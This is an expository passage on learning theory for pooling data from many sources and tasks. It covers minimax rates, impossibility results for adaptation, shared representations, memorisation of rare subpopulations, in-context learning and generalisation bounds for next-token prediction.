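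β = 1 covers labels without noise, and also noisy labels that are right with a probability of at least, say, 60% on every input. A smaller β allows some labels to be arbitrarily close to coin flips.

### The best rate when we know the exponents

Order the sources so that ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂ ≤ …, and count the target's own data as a source with exponent 1. For datasets of equal size, Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2022 theorem puts the best achievable excess risk at

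min over t of (n·t)^(−1/((2−β)·ρ_t))

up to constants and logarithms. This is the minimax rate. A learner that knows the exponents attains it by training on the best t sources, and if all exponents are at least 1, no learner can guarantee less over all problems with those exponents. The formula compares only as many options as there are datasets, although there are about 2^T ways to choose a subset.

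The best choice of sources may leave out most of the data. Suppose β = 0 and each source has n = 100 samples, with ten sources at ρ = 1 and 990 at ρ = 3. Using only the ten good sources gives 1,000^(−1/2), or about 0.03, while using all the sources gives 100,000^(−1/6), or about 0.15.

Pooling can hurt even when there is only one source and it has the same best classifier as the target. Suppose the target's data contain 100 labels for the ambiguous shape, of which 75% are right on average. A majority vote among them almost never fails. Adding 80,000 labels from a source that is right 50.1% of the time makes the pooled vote wrong about 23% of the time, because the source's margin of right over wrong votes has a standard deviation of 283, while the target's margin averages only 50.

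With only one source, a 2019 procedure by Hanneke and Kpotufe is adaptive, meaning that it reaches the best rate without knowing ρ.

### A few clean sources among many noisy ones

With many sources, adaptation can be impossible. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove this with two kinds of source:

- **Clean sources** contain only the ambiguous shape and always label it correctly.
- **Noisy sources** contain the shape with probability about ε^β, and their labels for it are right with a probability only slightly above one half, by an amount of order ε^(1−β). The value of ε depends on n and T in such a way that all the noisy datasets together don't settle the question.

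A clean source produces n copies of the shape, all with the correct label, so knowing which sources are clean would give the answer immediately. But a noisy source sometimes, by chance, produces n copies that all have the same wrong label.

For example, let β = 0, so that noisy sources also contain only the shape, and let n = 10, with 100 clean sources and 10.24 million noisy ones. A noisy dataset has about one chance in 1,024 of being unanimous for any given label, so about 10,000 noisy datasets are unanimous for the right label and about 10,000 for the wrong one. The difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of 141, while the clean datasets add only 100 to the right label's count. The wrong label therefore has more unanimous datasets about a quarter of the time.

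The argument works only if the number of unanimous noisy datasets grows as we add noisy sources. For fixed n, that number scales as T·ε^(nβ). Since ε scales as T^(−1/(2−β)), the number scales as T^(1 − nβ/(2−β)), which grows with T only if n < 2/β − 1. The theorem therefore covers only datasets of one or two examples at β = 1/2, and up to 18 examples at β = 0.1.

Under this restriction, and with enough noisy sources, no learner that doesn't know the exponents can guarantee a rate better than m^(−1/(2−β)), where m is the number of target examples. The sources then don't help in the worst case, although a learner given a ranking of them can reach any desired accuracy with the same data. The result holds even if the learner knows both distributions and lacks only the correct label for the shape and the list of clean sources.

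### What restores good rates

A ranking of the sources by exponent is enough to reach the minimax rate. The learner doesn't need the exponents themselves or β. The procedure works like this:

1. For each t, merge the t highest-ranked datasets.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error on the merged data is close enough to the lowest one that chance could explain the gap.
3. Return any classifier that step 2 keeps for every t.

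The best classifier probably passes for every t, so the final set isn't empty. Any classifier that passes at the best value of t has low risk on the target, and the learner doesn't need to know which value that is.

The ranking can be rough, because it only needs to put each source on the correct side of the best cut-off. For example, we might rank post offices by how similar their scanners are to the target's. When data arrive over time from a slowly changing distribution, we can rank the most recent examples first. The error can then go to zero even if the distribution keeps changing by a fixed amount at every step.

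Low noise also restores good rates, and at β = 1 pooling is nearly optimal for every target at once. If the pooled classifier's excess risk on each source is multiplied by n, the sum over all sources is of order (nT)^((1−β)/(2−β)), ignoring capacity and logarithms. This is constant at β = 1. No term in the sum is negative, because the same classifier is best on every source. So if ten sources with 1,000 examples between them have the target's distribution, the excess risk on the target is at most the sum divided by 1,000.

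At β = 1 the total doesn't grow with T, and the uninformative sources add only a logarithmic factor. At β = 0 the total grows like √(nT). With n = 100 and T = 10,000 it reaches 1,000, so the bound on the excess risk is 1, which is vacuous.

The same sum shows that pooling works at any noise level if a fixed fraction of the data comes from good sources. If half the sources have the target's distribution, the excess risk on the target is at most twice the average excess risk over all sources. This relies on the uninformative datasets being genuine random samples. Hanneke and Kpotufe contrast this case with settings where an adversary can corrupt up to half of the datasets and no procedure can achieve a rate faster than 1/n.

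### More examples per source

The restriction n < 2/β − 1 left open whether larger datasets would let a learner compare sources and pick out the good ones. *When More Data Doesn't Help*, a 2026 paper by Hanneke and Mingyue Xu, proves that when 0 < β < 1, for any n, there is a collection of sources on which every adaptive learner fails.

Its construction has no clean sources. Some sources are fair and the rest are noisier, and the target has the same distribution as the fair ones but no data of its own. In both kinds, the ambiguous shape appears with probability C_β·e^β, and its label is right with probability 1/2 + e^(1−β)/(2C_β). Choosing the wrong classifier then costs an excess risk of exactly e. The two kinds differ only in the value of e:

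- fair sources: e = (n√T)^(−1/(2−β))
- noisier sources: e = (nT)^(−1/(2−β))

About √(T·n^(nβ/(2−β))) of the T sources are fair. If T is at least n^(nβ/(1−β)), the theorem gives every adaptive learner an excess risk of at least order

(n√T)^(−1/(2−β))

Extra sources still help, but only as much as if √T of the T datasets contributed. A learner that knows which sources are fair does better by a factor that grows with n.

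At β = 1/2, the condition on T becomes T ≥ n^n, which is 3,125 sources for n = 5 and ten billion for n = 10. The table gives results for the construction at these values of n and T, with C_β = 2. The last three columns are approximate probabilities of choosing the wrong classifier. The best adaptive rule gives more weight to datasets in which the shape appears several times, because those are more likely to be fair.

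| n | T | Fair sources | Fair sources only | Pooling | Best adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 214 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 7 | 823,543 | 8,786 | 1.4% | 9% | 6% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 4.6 million | 0.00007% | 8% | 3% |

Knowing which sources are fair makes almost no difference with five examples per source and a very large difference with ten, but the large difference requires ten billion datasets.

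The last column falls as n grows, although the theorem implies that it should stay above a constant. This is because the proof mistakenly drops a term close to 1 from a sum before raising that sum to the power n, which makes the condition on T slightly too weak. A larger T fixes this, and the extra factor grows more slowly than n^(nβ/(1−β)), so the conclusion still holds.

The title also needs a qualification, because the noise levels in the construction depend on n. The theorem provides a new, noisier group of offices for each larger n, rather than one fixed group whose data stay uninformative however much they collect. With T = 3,125 and β = 1/2, the theorem doesn't apply to datasets of more than five examples.

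In this construction, pooling is nearly optimal among adaptive learners. Its excess risk matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

### Intersecting confidence sets

A simpler example with β = 0 shows that pooling isn't always the best adaptive method. Every input is the ambiguous shape. One source has the target's distribution and labels the shape correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, while the labels in all the others are fair coin tosses.

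When ε = √(ln(1/δ)/n), a majority vote within the informative dataset is wrong with probability at most δ. But if T is at least δ^(−8), any learner that doesn't know which dataset is informative errs with probability at least 0.146. For δ = 0.1, this threshold is 100 million datasets, whatever n is. With that many datasets and n = 1,000, the informative dataset has about 548 correct labels, and more than 100,000 of the coin-tossing datasets have at least as many labels for the wrong answer.

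T doesn't have to grow with n here because the signal weakens as n increases. The paper points out that this example doesn't by itself rule out adaptation. The minimax rate for these exponents is of order 1/√n, as is ε, so a learner that errs with constant probability still matches it up to constants. A learner that knows which dataset is informative beats the minimax rate only because that rate is for the worst problem with the same exponents.

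Now suppose that the signal is strong and stays fixed as n grows. The informative dataset has 1,000 labels, each right 90% of the time, and is pooled with 4,000 datasets of 1,000 coin tosses each. The informative dataset gives the right label an average lead of 800, but the coin tosses shift that lead at random with a standard deviation of 2,000, so pooling chooses the wrong label about 34% of the time.

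A better method keeps, for each dataset separately, the classifiers whose training error is close enough to the lowest that chance could explain the gap, and returns any classifier kept for every dataset. A majority among 1,000 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 32, so a tolerance of 160 keeps both classifiers for almost every uninformative dataset. The informative dataset, with its majority of 800, excludes the wrong classifier. If T grows in proportion to n, this method's excess risk is of order 1/n, while pooling's stays above a positive constant.

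When one source has exponent 1 and the others have exponent ∞, the method's excess risk is at most of order √(ln T/n), which is close to the minimax rate. But the method never combines evidence across datasets. If each of 3,125 offices supplies five labels that are barely better than coin tosses, no single dataset is enough to rule anything out, and pooling works better. Nobody has found an adaptive method optimal in both situations, or worked out the best rate such a method could guarantee.

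### Do these results need too many sources?

For the classification problem above, the theorems largely describe worst cases with unrealistically many datasets. Both impossibility theorems need T to grow at least exponentially with n, and *When More Data Doesn't Help* acknowledges that collaborations of this size hardly occur in practice. Pooling is within logarithmic factors of the minimax rate if T is at most a power of ln n. The paper leaves open what happens in between, including whether adaptation is possible below some threshold polynomial in n and impossible above it. A hospital network with 200 sites and 1,000 patients per site falls in this gap.

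In some problems, though, not knowing how relevant the sources are can raise the error substantially even when there are few of them. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study the estimation of d unknown numbers, such as an average or a set of regression coefficients, when each source's true values differ from the target's by an unknown bias. They take the ratio of the lowest mean squared error achievable without knowing how large the biases may be to that of an oracle given this information. With one source, the ratio is at most logarithmic. With any fixed number of sources above one, it can be of order n/(d·m) when that is above 1, where m is again the number of target examples.

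Two sources are enough to show where this ratio comes from. Suppose one of them is unbiased, but we don't know which. An oracle that knows which has an error of about d/n. If the two sources' true values lie about 1/√m apart, we can't reliably identify the unbiased source from the target's m examples, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of about 1/m. That is n/(d·m) times the oracle's error, or 100 times when d = 10, m = 100 and n = 100,000. More data per source increases the ratio because it reduces only the oracle's error.

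This problem differs from classification, and its benchmark is an oracle that knows a bound on each source's bias. But the result shows that exponentially many sources aren't always needed. As in classification, extra knowledge helps. Chakraborty and Maity obtain better guarantees when we can order the sources by bias, when the sources form a few clusters, or when the misleading sources are far enough from the target for a simple test to detect them.

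### Sources that share only a representation

Neither impossibility theorem covers a structured common representation, such as the k-dimensional subspace in the linear models. Both assume that all tasks have the same best classifier. Dropping this assumption can only make the learner's job harder, so adaptation remains impossible when the best classifiers may differ. But a low-dimensional h with simple heads is an additional restriction, and the hard examples are little help in judging its value. They require only two classifiers that differ on a single input, and a representation can't simplify that choice.

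The impossibility theorems are also consistent with the bounds for shared representations, because the head term in those bounds shrinks only with a task's own data. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that removes the dependence on the target's own data when the learner doesn't know which sources to trust.

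## Pooled data with no record of which task each example came from

In the post-office problem, we knew which office each image came from, but not whether that information was useful. Many large datasets don't record which task each example came from. A web crawl, for example, mixes recipes, contracts and source code without marking which prediction problem each sentence belongs to.

### The step that needs the task names

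The learner can compute the features h(x) without knowing which task x came from, but it needs to know the task to pick the head f_t. Aliakbarpour and colleagues make this explicit by treating the representation and all the heads as one function g(t, x) = f_t(h(x)), which cannot be evaluated without the task's number t.

Training error becomes meaningless if the learner can instead use whichever head fits each training example. If one head always outputs "yes" and another always outputs "no", every example fits one of the two, even if the labels are random. A free choice among K heads adds log₂ K bits of freedom per example, and a yes/no label contains only one bit. So a learner that doesn't know which task each example came from must either fit one predictor to the whole pool or find out which examples belong together.

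### Two tasks that disagree on some inputs

Suppose half of the pooled examples come from each of two tasks. A fraction q of each task's inputs comes from a common region, where the two tasks have the same input distribution but opposite labels. The rest come from a region unique to that task. An input from the common region is equally likely to belong to either task, so any prediction there is wrong half the time. Elsewhere, a single predictor can match the labels of both tasks. The best single predictor therefore has a risk of q/2.

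This error is 50% at q = 1, 1% at q = 0.02 and zero at q = 0, as in the earlier example of firms that each filled in their own block of a form. If q = 1 and one task supplies only 1% of the pool, the best single predictor follows the common task. Its overall risk is 1%, but it is wrong on every input from the rare task.

If the two input distributions overlap unevenly, q is the probability they have in common, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event). For tasks that always disagree, q/2 is also the lowest error rate of any rule that guesses the task from the input.

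Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, use the same distance to measure how far the distribution a learner has estimated is from that of a new task. They bound it by the sum of four errors, which are due to variability among the tasks, the limits of the model class, a shortage of data, and any shift between old and new tasks. More data reduces only the error due to the shortage. Even if there is no shift and the learner has matched the pooled distribution exactly, the error due to task variability remains.

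For that case, their formula says that the probability of an error of α or more is at most V/α², where V is the largest variance across tasks that any event's probability can have. This is correct for an event fixed in advance, but it fails for total variation distance, which takes the worst event for each task separately. For example, if 20 equally common tasks occupy separate regions, every task is at distance 0.95 from the pool. But V is at most 1/4, so the formula wrongly implies that the error exceeds 0.9 at most 31% of the time.

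The measure is also more pessimistic than the risk. In the same example, the inputs identify the task, so one pooled predictor can label every input correctly. The 0.95 reflects uncertainty about which region the next inputs will come from.

### Finding the boundaries

A small q limits the error that missing names make unavoidable. It doesn't limit how much data the learner needs to reach that error. With names, a linear model with k features and T heads has kd + kT unknowns. Without them, the learner also has to find where one task's region ends and the next begins. If that takes a linear score on the raw input for each task, it adds about dT unknowns. Dividing by nT gives

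kd/(nT) + k/n + d/n

The last term is the error from learning a task alone. With d = 1,000, k = 5, T = 1,000 and n = 5,000, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2, so telling the tasks apart adds far more to the bound than solving them does.

This is only a parameter count, and it is pessimistic in several situations. If the learned features also separate the tasks, each boundary has about k unknowns instead of d. If wide gaps separate the regions, many boundaries work equally well, and the inputs may form visible clusters even without labels. The learner can also misplace a boundary without increasing its error wherever the neighbouring tasks agree on the labels.

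### Small groups from one task

Often the task labels are missing, but we know that a few examples share a task because one customer wrote them or they come from one document. Even two examples per group can be enough to find the shared representation.

Suppose an input is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In half of the tasks the label equals the first sign, and in the other half it is the opposite. The learner doesn't know which position matters. A single example gives no information about this, because the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the input is. But for two examples from the same task, the product of the labels always equals the product of the first signs, because any flip cancels. The product of the signs at any other position matches the product of the labels only half the time. With d = 1,000, 20 such pairs rule out all the wrong positions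 with a probability of about 99.9%. One labelled example from a new task then determines whether its labels equal the first sign or the opposite.

*Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs in the same way. Each task has one of k coefficient vectors w_1, …, w_k, and a share p_j of the tasks has w_j. For two examples from one task, the matrix y₁y₂·x₁x₂ᵀ has expected value Σ_j p_j w_jw_jᵀ, whose main directions span the subspace containing all the vectors. The method of moments of Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan squares a single label instead. It needs no groups, but it relies on normally distributed inputs. In the example with signs, the squared label is always 1, so the method gives no information about the subspace.

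The full procedure uses groups of three sizes:

1. Pairs from many tasks give the subspace.
2. Tasks with about √k examples each form clusters. Inside the subspace, the learner estimates the distance between two tasks' coefficient vectors without estimating the vectors themselves, which would take about k examples per task.
3. Each cluster now gives a rough coefficient vector. About log k examples are enough to place any further task in its cluster, and the learner refits each vector on the enlarged cluster.

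For d = 1,000 and k = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about ten million examples from tasks with only a few examples each, plus 1,000 tasks with ten examples each. A task learned alone would need about 1,000 examples. Earlier methods for tasks with one example each needed exponentially many tasks. The guarantee requires the k vectors to be well separated and none of them to be too rare. The inputs must vary equally in all directions, or the learner must have enough inputs to rescale them. The √k in step 2 is necessary, because even testing whether two datasets have the same coefficient vector takes that many examples from each.

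For yes/no labels, Aliakbarpour and colleagues found that the minimum group size is exactly k + 2 examples per task when the representation can be any linear map to k features and each head thresholds a weighted sum of those features. They make no assumption about the inputs, but assume that some representation and heads make no mistakes. Every possible labelling of k + 1 points in general position in k dimensions can be fitted by some head, so a group of that size is consistent with nearly any representation. With k + 2 points, no head can fit some of the labellings, so the learner chooses the representation that makes the smallest share of groups impossible to fit.

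For k = 1, suppose many lenders judge applicants by the same hidden score, and each lender accepts everyone above its own cut-off. If a lender accepts one applicant and rejects another, the accepted applicant has the higher score. Two decisions per lender are therefore enough, with a number of lenders of order d·ln(1/ε)/ε². One decision per lender is not, because the cut-off is unknown and a single decision is consistent with any score.

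For larger k, the price of tiny groups is an enormous number of them. The bound on the number of tasks is

dk²·(c·ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2)

for some constant c. With d = 1,000, k = 5, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, seven examples per task call for about 86 trillion tasks. If each task has about 1,150 examples instead, a number of tasks of order d is enough, again without constants, for a learner that may return any procedure for handling new tasks, not only a representation. With the learned representation, a new task takes about k/ε² = 500 examples of its own. Seven examples therefore help to find the common features even though they are far too few to solve the task they come from. Aliakbarpour and colleagues offer this as a reason to add many very small sources to the training data of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. The theorem works only if the learner knows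 which examples came from the same source.

### Assigning each task to one of a few predictors

In other cases we know which task each example came from but not which tasks are alike. *Learning Multiple Tasks using Shared Hypotheses* (Crammer and Mansour, 2012) lets the learner build a pool of K predictors and assign each task to one of them. This is a special case of f_t(h(x)), where h(x) consists of the K predictors' outputs and f_t selects one of them.

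Let C be the VC dimension of the class from which the learner draws the pool. There are K^T ways to assign the tasks. Multiplying by the number of ways in which the pool can label the data for a given assignment leads to a VC dimension of order at most

T·log K + KC·log(TKC)

and never more than TC. Up to logarithms, risk then exceeds training error by at most about √(log K/n + KC/(nT)). The cost of the pool falls with all nT examples, while the cost of choosing from it falls only with n. The choice is cheap, because it takes log K where a fresh predictor would take C. With C = 1,000, K = 10, n = 100 and T = 10,000, and with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives √(0.033 + 0.01), or about 0.21. Learning each task alone gives √(1,000/100), or 3.2, which is vacuous. Crammer and Mansour also construct a class whose VC dimension is at least KC and at least T·min(C, log K), so neither term is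 an artefact of the proof.

The method still needs a record of which examples share a task, because the learner has to send all n examples of a task to the same predictor. If every example were its own task, n would be 1 and the choice term alone would be at least 1. The bound would then fail in the same way as when the learner can freely choose a head for each example.

The algorithm resembles k-means clustering. It randomly assigns tasks to predictors, then alternates between fitting each predictor to the data of its assigned tasks and moving each task to the predictor with the lowest error on that task. Using the same examples for both steps led to overfitting in practice, so the usual version splits each task's data between them.

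One test used 200 tasks with six training examples each. The inputs had 20 dimensions, and the label was the sign of one coordinate in some tasks and the opposite sign in the others. A single predictor for all tasks had an error rate of 50%, as expected with opposite labels. Training a separate predictor for each task gave about 30%, and a pool of two predictors gave about 5%. Allowing up to 14 predictors raised the error to about 10%. In a second test, the tasks followed ten different rules and had 25 examples each. Separate training had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 11% for a pool of 22 predictors. The gain was smaller partly because separate training had about four times as many examples per task as in the first test.

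### Letting the context reveal the task

A language model receives no task name when we use it, but its prompt can contain examples. In in-context learning, the model adapts to these examples while its weights stay fixed, so they serve as a small group from one task.

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) models pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks. Each training string comes from one task, drawn at random, and the learner is never told which. A predictor that matches this mixture weights each task in proportion to its pretraining frequency times the probability of the prompt under that task. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common tasks, and each example in the prompt is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under the true task as under any other. The true task's weight is 0.1% before any examples, 29% after three and 96% after five. At this rate, about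 seven more examples make up for a task being a million times rarer.

Their central lemma makes the argument rigorous by showing that the probability of the prompt under any wrong task, relative to its probability under the true task, falls exponentially in the number of examples m and in Δ, the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true task and another task. The lemma assumes that every token has probability at least c₂ and that consecutive examples in the prompt are nearly independent. They also assume a minimum frequency for every task.

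The lemma also requires Δ to be greater than 8·ln(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₁ ≤ 1 measures the independence. With 30,000 possible tokens, c₂ is at most 1/30,000, so each example has to provide more than 82 nats of evidence. The label in the paper's model is a single token, which can provide at most ln(1/c₂), less than an eighth of the required amount, so the inputs must provide the rest. The theorem therefore covers only tasks whose inputs look very different, which excludes tasks that give opposite labels to the same inputs, such as those in the example with signs.

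This also explains why the lemma still holds when the labels in the prompt are flipped at random. Wies and colleagues cite experiments in which random labels barely reduced performance, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it. That conclusion is sound for tasks that can be identified from the inputs alone, but in the example with signs, random labels would remove all the information about the task.

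The theorem's first assumption is that pretraining has brought the model's next-token probabilities within ε of the true ones after every possible preceding string, including strings that never occurred in training. Bounds on pretraining usually control only the average error over the training distribution, which can be small even when the model does badly on rare tasks. The theorem therefore covers only the difficulty of recognising a task, and assumes that the model has already learned the tasks without being given their names.

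Recognition can also fail when the prompt gives too little evidence. Suppose a prompt favours the right task by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but a rival task is a million times as common in the training text. The mixture then favours the rival by about 45 to 1. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes hallucination as a model following a frequent pattern in its pretraining data when the prompt calls for something else. Even a predictor that matches the mixture perfectly makes such errors, though it is still right as often as possible over the whole mixture.

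### Which tasks to pretrain on

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculate how the mixture of pretraining tasks affects in-context learning. Each context contains examples from one linear regression task and a final input whose label the model must predict. The pretraining and test tasks come from normal distributions with different covariances, and the model is a simplified form of attention. The paper gives an exact formula for the error when the dimension, the context length and the numbers of contexts and tasks all grow together. One part of the error depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The other measures misalignment between the pretraining and test tasks, and is larger if the test tasks rely on directions that were weak in pretraining.

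Increasing the number of distinct pretraining tasks lowers the error when the pretraining and test distributions are well aligned, but can raise it when the test tasks lie along weak directions. The same measure of alignment predicted how the error of a small two-layer transformer changed with the test distribution, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.39 for a standard index of similarity between matrices.

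When there are few distinct pretraining tasks, pretraining on a distribution concentrated on fewer directions can give a lower test error than pretraining on the test distribution itself, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. The advantage fades as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration is harmful. The task diversity condition for named tasks favours an even spread over all directions, since an even spread protects against the worst new task. The formula of Letey and colleagues instead averages over a known distribution of new tasks, for which an even spread can be wasteful.

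### Tasks that appear only once

Many tasks may be so rare that the pool has only one example of each, or none. *Does Learning Require Memorization* (Feldman, 2019) studies this case. The data come from T subpopulations that share no inputs, and every member of a subpopulation has the same label. The learner receives N examples without being told which subpopulation each came from or how common each subpopulation is. At most, it knows roughly how the frequencies vary, for example that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare.

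Call an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation. Feldman proves that for every learning algorithm

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the predictor gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(N−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(N−1)]

and α is the frequency of a random subpopulation. τ₁ is the frequency we should expect of a subpopulation after seeing it exactly once. A wrong answer on a subpopulation adds its frequency to the error, so on average each unfitted singleton costs τ₁. The theorem has similar terms for subpopulations seen twice or more. Its benchmark is the best algorithm, whereas most of the earlier bounds compare with the best predictor in a class. A perfect predictor exists here, but no algorithm can find it from N examples.

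Singletons matter because the learner can't identify which of them will recur. Suppose half of the probability is spread over N/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/N each, and the other half over N²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/N² each. About 27% of the singletons come from the more frequent kind, and fitting them reduces error. The other 73% come from subpopulations that will almost never appear again. A learner that could distinguish the two kinds could ignore the rarer one, but a learner that can't must fit all the singletons to reach near-optimal error.

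Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i and T = N = 50,000. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds about 0.47/N to its error. A learner that only guesses on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15% with ten classes, and 4 points above the optimum of 8.5% with two.

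The extra error from ignoring singletons depends on having subpopulations with frequencies around 1/N. If all the frequencies are either much larger than 1/N or at most 1/(2N²), ignoring every singleton adds a total of at most 1/N to the error, even if singletons make up much of the data.

Real images rarely repeat exactly, so fitting one helps only if the predictor then gives the same answer to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling, and the added error from not fitting a singleton is multiplied by the strength of the coupling. Nearest-neighbour prediction has full coupling if the subpopulations are tight and far apart. Linear classifiers have nearly full coupling when the dimension is around N² and the subpopulations are nearly perpendicular. For deep networks, Feldman argues by analogy with these two cases.

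The theorem requires the predictor to fit singletons, which isn't always the same as memorising them. A learner memorises a label if it gets the example right only because that example was in the training set. Memorisation is necessary only if the other data don't predict the label, so the case for it assumes that the subpopulations have separate inputs and that their labels carry no information about one another.

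Suppose instead that a shared representation lets the learner predict a rare subpopulation's label with 90% confidence. In the yes/no case, a learner that never memorises then loses about 0.8 points instead of 4. A representation learned from common tasks can therefore replace most of the memorisation for rare tasks, but only if the rare tasks use it.

There is good evidence that memorisation matters for images. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman identified memorised training examples in standard image collections and found that removing them lowered test accuracy significantly. Many of these examples were visually similar to a test image, and accuracy on that image dropped when the training example was missing. Each collection defines a single task with hidden subpopulations, so the experiments don't test what happens when the labels of different tasks conflict.

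### Facts that text mentions once

Some of what a language model learns fits Feldman's assumption closely. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on the hallucination rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model (one fresh from pretraining) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

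The share of singletons matters because it is a good estimate of the total frequency of cases missing from the data. In Feldman's long-tailed example, this share is 17%. Guessing on the unseen 17% gives the optimal error rates of 8.5% for two classes and about 15% for ten. For birthdays, a guess is almost never correct, so almost all of the unseen share becomes error. The bound applies to models that answer from their training alone, so a system that looks facts up or declines to answer can do better. It also does not limit error on grammar or arithmetic, where the rest of the text is informative about a case that occurs only once.

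### Bounds for next-token pretraining

Text without task labels still has some structure, because the words of one document usually share a subject and a style. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, build a theory on this. The probability of the next token depends on the sum of two scores, one from a function common to all documents, which captures short-range regularities such as grammar, and one from a context function drawn afresh for each document. The common function corresponds to the shared representation and the context function to the head. The model isn't given the context, so it has to infer it from the document so far.

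Write T for the number of documents, n for their length in tokens and W for the size of the vocabulary. Up to logarithms, the expected excess risk of the trained transformer is at most of order

W/T + T^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + a)) + n^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + b)) + a small term that shrinks as W grows

Here β₁ and β₂ measure how smooth the common function and the context functions are, and a and b are the numbers of variables on which they depend. The first term is the error from learning a numerical description of every token, the second is the error from learning the common function, and the third is the error from inferring the context. Suppose β₁ = β₂ = 1, a = 6, b = 4 and W = 30,000, with a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Ignoring constants, the three terms are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.1. Ten times as many documents would lower the first two to 0.003 and 0.018 but leave the third at 0.1. Only more tokens in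 the document itself reduce the third term, just as only a task's own examples reduce the term for its head in the earlier bounds.

In the proof, the transformer predicts from what followed similar tokens earlier in the same document. It needs no document labels, because document boundaries already mark which tokens share a context.

The first two terms fall with the number of documents, not the total number of tokens. One reason is that the theorem's training objective uses only the last token of each document, whereas real pretraining uses them all. Whether longer documents can speed up learning of the common function is an open question. The model is also too smooth to generate realistic text, as the paper acknowledges. It gives no token a negligible probability, whereas in real text most tokens have almost no chance of appearing at most positions.

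Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, bound the excess risk without modelling shared context. For N sequences of m tokens and a transformer with Θ parameters, their bound has terms of order √(Θ/(Nm)) and √(1/m), up to logarithms, plus 4B·disc, where B is the largest possible loss and disc measures how much the sequences' distributions differ. disc is zero only if all the distributions are identical, and more data does not reduce it. Once disc reaches 1/4, its term is at least B and the bound is vacuous.

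A pool of recipes, contracts and source code would probably have a large disc, but the differences between them need not do any harm. A single predictor can handle all three if the text reveals which kind it is (the case q = 0). The disc term also looks avoidable. Li and colleagues define risk as an average over the same distributions that supplied the training sequences. Baxter's argument, which swaps training examples with fresh ones from the same task, works for that average if we treat each sequence as one example from its own task. In its simplest form, the argument gives a bound that does not improve with longer sequences. A term for differing distributions is needed only when we ask about kinds of text that were not in the pool.

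*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) counts every token towards the sample size. Its bound on the expected gap between risk and training error is proportional to √(τ·I/(NT)), where NT is here the total number of tokens in N sequences of length T. I is the mutual information between the trained weights and the training data, and τ is the mixing time, which measures how quickly a sequence's dependence on its past fades. The bound also grows with the number of preceding tokens the model uses.

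Hidden tasks are a problem for any bound that relies on mixing. If a document keeps one subject throughout, its first page is still informative about its last, however long the document is, so pooled text has no useful mixing time as a single process. The tokens do mix once we condition on the document's context. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber do this in their analysis, but it adds a term that only longer individual documents can reduce.
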